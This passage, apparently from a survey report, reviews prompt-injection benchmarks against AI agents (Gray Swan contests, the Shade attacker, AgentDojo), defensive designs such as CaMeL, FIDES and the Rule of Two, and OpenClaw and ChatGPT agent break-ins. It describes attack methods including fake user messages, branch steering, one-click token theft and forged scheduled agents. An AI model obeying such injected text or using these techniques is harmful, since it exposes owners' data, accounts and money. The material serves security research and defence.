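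After the organisers removed duplicates, about 272,000 attempts remained, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. Attackers broke a much larger share of the scenarios at least once, 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates include only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and passed the concealment check in about half of those cases. Attacks that the agent discloses still do harm, because the owner may learn of a transfer to a stranger only after the money is gone.

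In other respects, the rates overstate how often attacks would succeed in everyday use. The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models are also about a year old, and most ran with reasoning switched off.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the link between that score and resistance to attack was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a company's training methods matter more than capability.

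They then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who gets past the best model can expect to get past many others. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Text that imitated the format of a conversation, including fake messages from the user, worked in about 30% of reruns, as we would expect if models rank sources by how they look. A single template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

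### Fixed attacks and the arithmetic of repetition

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its 2026 competitions into a fixed benchmark that it runs against each new model. The version Anthropic reports has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, chosen because they worked on several models. The benchmark estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
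|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where the attack success rate at fifteen attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. For *p* = 0.1% this gives about 1.5%, more than the 1.0% in the table. Rounding could explain the difference, because a true rate of 0.07% would round to 0.1% and give 1.0% over fifteen attempts. Anthropic also counts five successes in 7,124 runs of this benchmark, which is 0.07%. The difference could also mean that the attempts were correlated, so that an attack which failed once was likely to fail again, but the figures don't require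 this.

The Fable 5 results are better evidence that attempts are correlated. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, 8.6% of attacks would succeed within fifteen attempts. Even the lowest rate that rounds to 0.6% would produce 7.9%, but the reported figure is 6.5%. A likely reason is that a few scenarios are much easier to break than the rest. Suppose an agent never fails in nine scenarios out of ten and fails 6% of the time in the tenth. Its average failure rate for one attempt is 0.6%. Over fifteen attempts, the attacker has a 60% chance of breaking the tenth scenario and no chance of breaking the others, so the average rises only to 6.0%, even though an owner whose agent is in the tenth scenario faces a 60% risk.

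If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an email sent to a thousand agents has one expected success. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. But they are far from independent when every agent runs the same model and reads the same email. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. An email that works could therefore succeed against hundreds of similar agents, while most other emails would succeed against none. Real mailboxes differ more than test scenarios do, so the true number would be lower, but an average rate is still a poor guide to how bad the worst email could be.

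### Comparing one laboratory with another

OpenAI reports results on almost the same benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. At fifteen attempts, its attack success rates are 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's comparison, the best model from another company is Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others are between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is clearly the lowest of these rates, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the test conditions differed.

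Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection but with their other classifiers on, which sometimes passed a request to an older model. OpenAI supplied a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra filters. Gray Swan's contests produce attacks tailored to the models attacked in them, so models that took part tend to do worse on the benchmark than those that didn't. Anthropic now leaves out models that took part.

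Small changes in a model's settings can affect how often attacks succeed more than which company made the model. In a test of computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time when the model reasoned before acting and 3.57% when it didn't. Gray Swan later found that some results labelled "without thinking" in Anthropic's earlier reports came from runs with thinking on.

The companies' internal figures are even harder to compare. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted OpenAI's own attacker in 99.79% of queries, while Anthropic reports the share of attempts in which a different attacker succeeded on different tasks. The figure for a company's best model also doesn't apply to all its users. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol, which paying ChatGPT users received in October, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, the free version, resisted 95.80%. Attacks on Luna succeeded 4.2% of the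 time, about twenty times Astra's rate.

### Attackers that learn

A fixed benchmark contains attacks that people wrote for earlier models, and companies can train new models to resist them. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security, and it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and advice from people. The results for Fable 5.1 depend heavily on the task and on the attacker:

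| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

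The added safeguards were probes in the first three tests and the full auto mode in the browsing test.

In the first coding test, the probes stopped almost four-fifths of the otherwise successful attacks, but the attacker still broke 18 scenarios because it had 200 attempts at each. Against the stronger attacker, the probes again stopped more than three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks, but kept only two scenarios from being broken. A filter like this protects well against someone who sends one email, but much less well if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

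Almost all the failures in coding occurred after a separate classifier passed requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier watches for requests to help with hacking. In the first test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The stronger attacker also failed in all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, and succeeded only against Opus 4.8.

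A safeguard against one danger had therefore exposed users to another, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The zeros don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other requests, since the classifier had selected those because they looked like hacking. This distinction makes little difference to the owner, because when an agent hands a task to a weaker model, it is only as safe on that task as the weaker model.

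In these tests, Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later used for testing, an advantage no real attacker could have against a stranger's agent. But it trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1, whereas a fully adaptive attacker would have revised its attacks after seeing how Fable 5.1 and its probes responded.

### Whether injection is nearly solved

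The strongest grounds for optimism come from particular products. In the browsing test, auto mode stopped all 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1. Progress on computer use has also been fast. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Seven months later, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, though the tests may have differed. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, states that its benchmark is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim promotes the company's own benchmark, but it also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon had withstood the others.

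Anthropic adds that real attackers, unlike Shade, don't know the system they are attacking and are more likely to be noticed with each further attempt.

But the zero in the browsing test came from attacks that testers had developed against the older Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to get past auto mode. Even for attacks of the same kind, 1,100 failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.3%, assuming independent attempts. According to Dziemian and colleagues, the adaptive attacks in *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) could easily bypass other language-model defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%.

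In Anthropic's recent coding test, the Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 without probes. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios, so the low first figure mostly reflected the limits of the original attacker. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic but will use it as its main coding test from now on.

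Attacks also still succeed in public contests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 24 models from a November 2026 contest, with attack success rates ranging from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect both jailbreaks and injections, so these rates don't measure injections alone.

The optimistic figures deserve less weight the more an attacker can practise. Anthropic's point about unfamiliar systems is persuasive for an agent that a company has built privately. It is weaker for a consumer agent, because an attacker can open an account and test emails on their own copy, where no victim will notice the failures. The attacker would still have to guess what is in a particular owner's mailbox and which services the owner has connected.

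The best-protected products have nearly solved the problem of known attacks, but they remain vulnerable to a patient attacker with access to the same product. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better training alone won't be enough, and call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted content from steering it.

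## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

If some injections will always get through, the harm depends on what a deceived agent can do. An agent that can only read a calendar can't send money, however persuasive the email. Designers can therefore set limits in the ordinary software around the model, where an attacker's wording can't change them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

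### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, depended on the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. As Willison explained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), outside communication covers much more than sending messages. An agent that loads an image from a stranger's server can leak data in the address it requests, and a link can leak data the same way if the owner clicks it.

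According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this kind that researchers reported, usually by blocking the route the data took out. But nobody can do this for an owner who connects tools from several vendors, because each vendor controls only its own tool. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

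Removing any one ingredient prevents this kind of theft, but not every kind of harm. An agent that can't send data out could still delete its owner's files on a stranger's instructions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule that also covers damage. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
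- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window, so an injection from the last one is gone unless the agent saved it to memory. Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant, which could give up any of the three:

| What the agent gives up | How it would work | What the owner loses |
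|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from strangers and most businesses |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without the real mailbox | Nearly everything a personal agent is for |
| Free action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Some of the time it was meant to save |

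The trusted-sender version also fails if an attacker breaks into a friend's account.

An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised by a person or another reliable check. Meta's own Muse reads mail, uses private data and sends messages, so it asks for confirmation before each email or purchase, which is the kind of supervision the rule requires. Meta admits that the rule is a poor fit for background tasks, where stopping to ask is disruptive.

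An agent can also change properties partway through a session. It might research a trip on the open web without any private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the owner's files. An injection from the web would still be in its context, but couldn't make the agent send the files out.

### Least privilege and sandboxing

The Rule of Two applies to an agent as a whole, but an owner can also restrict each of its powers separately. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the powers its task requires. An agent that records the weather in a spreadsheet needs access to a forecast and one file, but not to the mailbox.

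Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer. The agent's runtime acts as the operating system's core and has to check the model's requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check should happen at every tool call. Many agents instead receive a broad credential at the start and can use it for anything. The check must establish that the owner authorised this particular use of the credential, or the agent becomes a confused deputy.

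All four OpenClaw-style agents that Pirch and colleagues examined processed incoming text and enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level, so an attacker who took over the text processing could also reach the restrictions. Operating systems keep such functions apart, and Pirch and colleagues think established techniques of this kind would fix many of the agents' flaws.

A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks the software inside it can reach. According to Sophos, a security company, OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but the owner has to switch this on. OpenClaw's documentation calls the container "not a perfect security boundary". With a tool called nono, the operating system enforces a list of permitted resources from the moment the agent starts, and the model can't override it.

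Sandboxes protect only what the task doesn't need. An agent that answers mail, for example, must be able to read and send it, so an attacker who injects an instruction can use both abilities. Protecting the mailbox requires some control over how data moves between permitted tools.

### One model that plans and one that reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the owner's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between the two models, storing text and passing it around.

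Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1, then to get a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display VAR2. Because the privileged model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2, not their contents, instructions hidden in the email never reach it.

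The one exception is when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "newsletter". The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes the assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection. The summary can also contain a trick aimed at the owner, such as a request to copy private text into a website.

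Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another flaw, which is that an injection can change the data the agent uses without changing its plan. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address and send the document to it. But an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document to the attacker.

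### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The planning model turns the owner's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It does this before the agent reads anything untrusted.
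2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. An address found in an email carries the email's tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It can allow the call, block it or ask the owner.

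For Bob's document, the policy might allow an address the owner already trusts and require confirmation for any other. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change the value of a variable but can't send instructions back to the planner. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this type of design mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value the system treats as trusted.

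The split also improves privacy. The company that runs the planning model sees the owner's request but not the emails, and the reading model can be small enough to run on the owner's device.

### Booking the flat that Bob recommended

Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, discuss an owner who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. They give a program of the kind that CaMeL's planner might write:

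1. Search the mailbox for messages from Bob that mention Airbnb, and stop if there are none.
2. Have a model extract the listing number, arrival date and departure date.
3. Give these three values to the booking tool.
4. Report the confirmation to the owner.

Suppose the inbox also contains a hostile email. If the search doesn't return it, no model reads it and it has no effect. The search might return it, though, because the sender is a different Bob or is pretending to be the right one. This is what the email could then achieve:

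| Attacker's aim | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the inbox, delete files or transfer money | No | The program contains no such step |
| Have the agent open other emails or websites | No | The program fixed the search in advance |
| Prevent the booking | Yes | The email can supply unusable details |
| Change the flat or the dates | Yes, unless a policy or the owner stops it | The program takes these values from the email |

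An ordinary agent with the same tools would be open to all four.

The tags show that the listing number came from an email. But a policy that rejected every listing from an email would also reject Bob's, which the owner asked the agent to use. A more useful policy could compare the sender's address with the one in the owner's contacts, set a maximum price, or show the owner the flat before paying. If an attacker has taken over Bob's account, the address will match, leaving only the price limit and the owner's judgement as safeguards.

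Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden and, like Meta's executives, worry that users will approve requests without thinking. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage security policies, because he has struggled with them himself despite two decades of work on application security.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

Microsoft's FIDES tracks data in a similar way, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels each piece of data to record whether it is trusted (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality).

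When the agent derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels. *z* is untrusted if either *x* or *y* is untrusted, and its permitted readers are those that both sources allow:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if untrusted data influenced neither the decision to make the call nor its important details. The confidentiality policy allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

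A developer can require a call to satisfy both policies or only one of them. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that the second option lets the agent send data to someone who isn't on the list of readers, but only if no attacker could have influenced the decision. An owner can then deliberately share a private file with a new person. *Flowsh* applies such labels to the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands on a computer.

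If FIDES used only labels, all the planner's decisions after reading one untrusted email would count as untrusted, and the integrity policy would block every payment. To avoid this, FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, much as Willison's controller does. The planner can still read a variable's contents, but after that it can't take consequential actions.

As a middle option, the planner can act on a yes-or-no answer about text it never reads. Suppose an owner asks the agent to check the last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The planner first has a quarantined model check the emails and answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the details into a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

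A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice from eight options carries three (log₂ 8), while free text has no such limit. A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer because an attacker can't fit a new instruction into one bit. But the attacker can still give a wrong answer and, for example, cause the agent to create a false meeting.

### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

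*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these designs use. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, set in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Each test case plants an injection in data the agent reads during a task. The benchmark records whether the attack succeeds and whether the agent completes the owner's task.

Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a fixed attack that had worked well on that model. Their basic agent reads everything directly. The task figures come from runs without attacks:

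| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. The checks provided the security, and the hidden variables recovered a small part of the usefulness lost to the checks. With a stronger planner, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, FIDES' lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

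A fixed attack is less of a weakness in this test than it would be in a test of a trained model or a filter. The policy depends on labels, not wording, so a more cleverly written email would be no more likely to get past it. The labelling is a bigger concern. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real owner doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The zeros also reflect a manual review, in which Costa and colleagues excluded three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted as successes against FIDES with checks. Across all the agents, the excluded cases included actions that the policies permitted and attacks that only altered text.

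*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL reached a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo with high task completion. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and a similar defence, DRIFT, on newer models and with attacks generated for the test. The attacks mostly succeeded in less than 3% of test cases. Task completion varied much more with the model, from 26.3% in one combination to 66.7% in another. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks, and the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded in 50.4% of test cases. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL took significantly longer than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

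### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

Li and colleagues object that AgentDojo makes designs of this kind look more capable than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. An agent asked to pay a named bill, for example, can decide in advance to read the file and send the money. Real tasks are often less predictable. A shop might ask the customer to log in and then email a one-time code, and an agent that can't act on anything it reads will get stuck at the login page.

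The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks, each of which requires new planning and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate was also 0%, as it would be for an agent that did nothing. Using GPT-4o, an undefended agent completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. DRIFT, which can revise its initial plan, completed 30.0% and let 0.8% of attacks through. The best compromise was SecAlign, the version of Llama whose only defense is training against injection. It completed 55.0% of the tasks, with an attack success rate of 9.0%.

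Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't show how often an owner would encounter such tasks. They also told the agents never to ask for confirmation, although asking the owner is one of the main ways such designs handle unexpected situations. They did not test FIDES, whose planner can react to what it reads.

AgentDojo may contain more of these tasks than Li and colleagues counted. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks as data-dependent. They used a broader definition, under which a task depends on data if no single sequence of steps and final answer would always work. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy was meant to block.

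One reply is that planners can prepare for most surprises. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page, and a quarantined model identifies which case applies. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

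The protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, it was 28%, which is the more relevant figure for a task like booking a flat, where the owner can't let the agent try five times and keep the best result.

Attackers can also exploit the branches. A page can deceive the quarantined model about what is on the screen, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice, and so steer the agent into a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm, but neither defense stopped the attacks reliably.

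A later design in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) limits the websites and tools that each branch may use, and requires the owner to supply any security-critical value missing from both the request and the approved sources. The attacker may still choose the branch, but it can no longer lead to an unapproved website.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that strict designs have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but think the comparison with unprotected agents is unfair. The protected agents had to work without any human help, while the unprotected ones had no restrictions, even though a careful owner would in practice make them ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed.

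With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that always asked for approval needed it about 48 times across all the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19 approvals. The basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner takes the policies into account to avoid breaking them.

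Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of data. If a colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the owner can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort but makes the single approval riskier, because Prudentia then treats every line of the email as trusted, including any hostile one the owner overlooked.

These replies only partly answer the objection. Most everyday requests either follow a predictable pattern or can wait while the agent asks its owner one question. An instruction such as "deal with whatever comes in" meets neither condition, and no design tested so far can carry it out safely without help.

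### Workflows built in advance

Geambasu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to CaMeL's planner writing its program within seconds, without anyone testing it. If Bob's email links to a shared document with the booking details, the program has no permission to open it. They propose that AI systems, working like a software team, design, attack and test a workflow for each common request before anyone relies on it. Many users could then get the workflow from a shared store, which would spread the effort of building it.

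For Bob's flat, such a team might drop the inbox search. A model would examine each incoming email and, if it recommended accommodation on a trusted booking site, add a button for booking it. The owner would choose the email by clicking its button. A hostile email could at worst make a button appear where it shouldn't, or supply wrong booking details. The same workflow could later handle a hotel that Alice recommended on WhatsApp.

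This is a proposal without test results. Geambasu and colleagues don't know whether owners would tolerate an inbox full of buttons, or whether automated teams can think of such designs. Requests nobody has made before would still need another method, at least until the team had built something for them. Any mistake in a shared workflow would also spread to everyone who used it.

### What the guarantees leave out

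CaMeL and FIDES control where data can go and which actions it can trigger, but they can't establish whether the data is true. A hostile email can supply the wrong flat. It can also make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which may cause the owner to miss an urgent message. The invented approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email would be labelled untrusted, but a real approval would get the same label.

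The guarantees also assume that the owner's request, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. If the owner pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planner will treat it as the owner's own words. Kolluri and colleagues exclude attacks hidden in a tool's description for the same reason.

FIDES restricts the direct movement of private data, but an agent's choices can also reveal information. Suppose an owner asks the agent to cancel a gym membership if a doctor's letter advises against exercise. Cancelling reveals something about the letter to the gym, even though the agent sends none of its text. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent such leaks because doing so would block almost every outward action by the agent once it had read anything private.

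Finally, a permitted action can still be a mistake. In one banking test, GPT-4o had to change the account password if there was a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious by its size alone, without reading the description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had looked only at trusted fields.

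## Break-ins that need no injection

An attacker who can log in to an agent, or copy its passwords, does not need to trick its model. Unauthorised access means using an agent, its accounts or its data without the right to do so. Attackers can get it by reaching the agent's controls, stealing its credentials or getting hostile software installed. Sometimes they can ask the agent for data in an ordinary-looking message, which is called agent phishing.

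Most of the weaknesses reported in OpenClaw are of these ordinary kinds. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws) between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Only 11 of them, or 2.3%, concerned the model's context window, where injections arrive. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) identifies 521 weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports. Of these, 35.3% were failures of access control and 16.7% were injection, a category that also includes ordinary programs that fail to check their input.

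These counts are a poor measure of danger, because nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit each weakness. A faulty password check is also easier to report as a bug than models' general tendency to follow instructions in text. But the counts do show that an owner who worries only about injection overlooks most of the known flaws.

### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

In February 2026 MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw. Its analysts took critical incidents that security researchers had reported, matched them to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and listed countermeasures. They also drew all the attack paths as one graph to find the techniques that recurred. The investigation covers four cases:

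| Date (2026) | What researchers found or built | What it led to |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet | Credentials for connected apps, and full control of the agent's container |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill on the marketplace ClawdHub, later ClawHub | The ability to run any code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A flaw triggered by one click on a link | Commands on the owner's computer, outside the sandbox |
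| 3 February | A web page containing an indirect injection | Remote control of the agent that lasted beyond the first contact |

All four cases come from researchers, so they show what was possible but not how many owners lost anything. MITRE separately rates the maturity of each technique. It lists hostile skills and theft through an agent's tools as "realized", and most of the others as only demonstrated. It concludes that the most dangerous exploits may be "high-level abuses of trust, configuration, and autonomy" rather than low-level bugs alone.

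### Reaching the controls

OpenClaw's control page lets the owner chat with the agent in a browser. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, the project's documentation tells owners who want remote access to use an encrypted tunnel. *ASTELD* (2026) explains that many owners have put the page on the open internet anyway, some by choice and others through a cloud installation or a mistake in configuring the container software Docker.

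In the January case, a stranger could read the agent's configuration file, which held credentials for the connected apps. The stranger could then have the agent run its skills by typing requests into the chat, as the owner would, and even a perfect defence against injected emails would not have prevented any of this.

Estimates of how many control pages are exposed vary widely. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 on 31 January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214 instances, 63% of them vulnerable. *ASTELD* cites about 500,000 for late March, while longform.social reports that Censys had confirmed 63,070 on 31 March.

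The counts probably differ because they measure different things. A scanner can recognise a control page by its title, but a visible page may still require a password. An instance can also drop out of a count when its owner closes one port without fixing the software behind it. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, though this doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. *ASTELD* reports about 15,000 instances that attackers could exploit directly through known flaws, which is a more useful figure for judging the danger.

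The usual fix is to keep the control page off the internet, require a password, and connect through a tunnel. This keeps out strangers who scan for open pages, but not an attacker who can act through the owner's browser, which already has access to the page.

Agents hosted by companies have no page for the owner to expose, but they have had the same problem with browsers. In July 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed a flaw in the agent builder of ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees use to create agents for their work. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how a single click on a prepared ChatGPT link could create a new agent inside the victim's company. The new agent inherited access to the apps the employee had already connected, such as email and cloud storage. It ran without approval prompts, and it ran on a schedule so that it kept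 taking orders from the attacker.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*, the victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, and have connected at least one app. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it by 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried instructions.

The case resembles prompt injection because the attacker's text steered a model. But the link put that text where the builder normally receives its user's request, so even a model that obeyed only its user would have built the agent. SecurityWeek classifies the flaw as cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a link makes a logged-in browser send a request its user never intended. Websites normally prevent this by checking that the user's own action started the request, which requires no improvement to the model.

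Closing the flaw stops new forged agents but would not by itself delete any existing ones, so a company would have to look for agents that nobody remembers creating. The damage a forged agent can do depends on what employees have connected. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says an agent's reach depends on permissions in the connected systems, the access granted to each app, and the connectors that administrators enable. Slack can't pause a run for a sign-in, so agents there generally use shared connections or ones their builder set up. A person who messages such an agent may therefore be using someone else's access.

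### Stealing the credentials

The one-click attack that MITRE investigated, which used the flaw CVE-2026-25253, began by stealing the owner's access token. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's control page took a gateway's address from a link and connected to it without asking, which sent the token to whoever had written the link. Because the attack ran through the owner's browser, it could reach a gateway that accepted connections only from the local computer.

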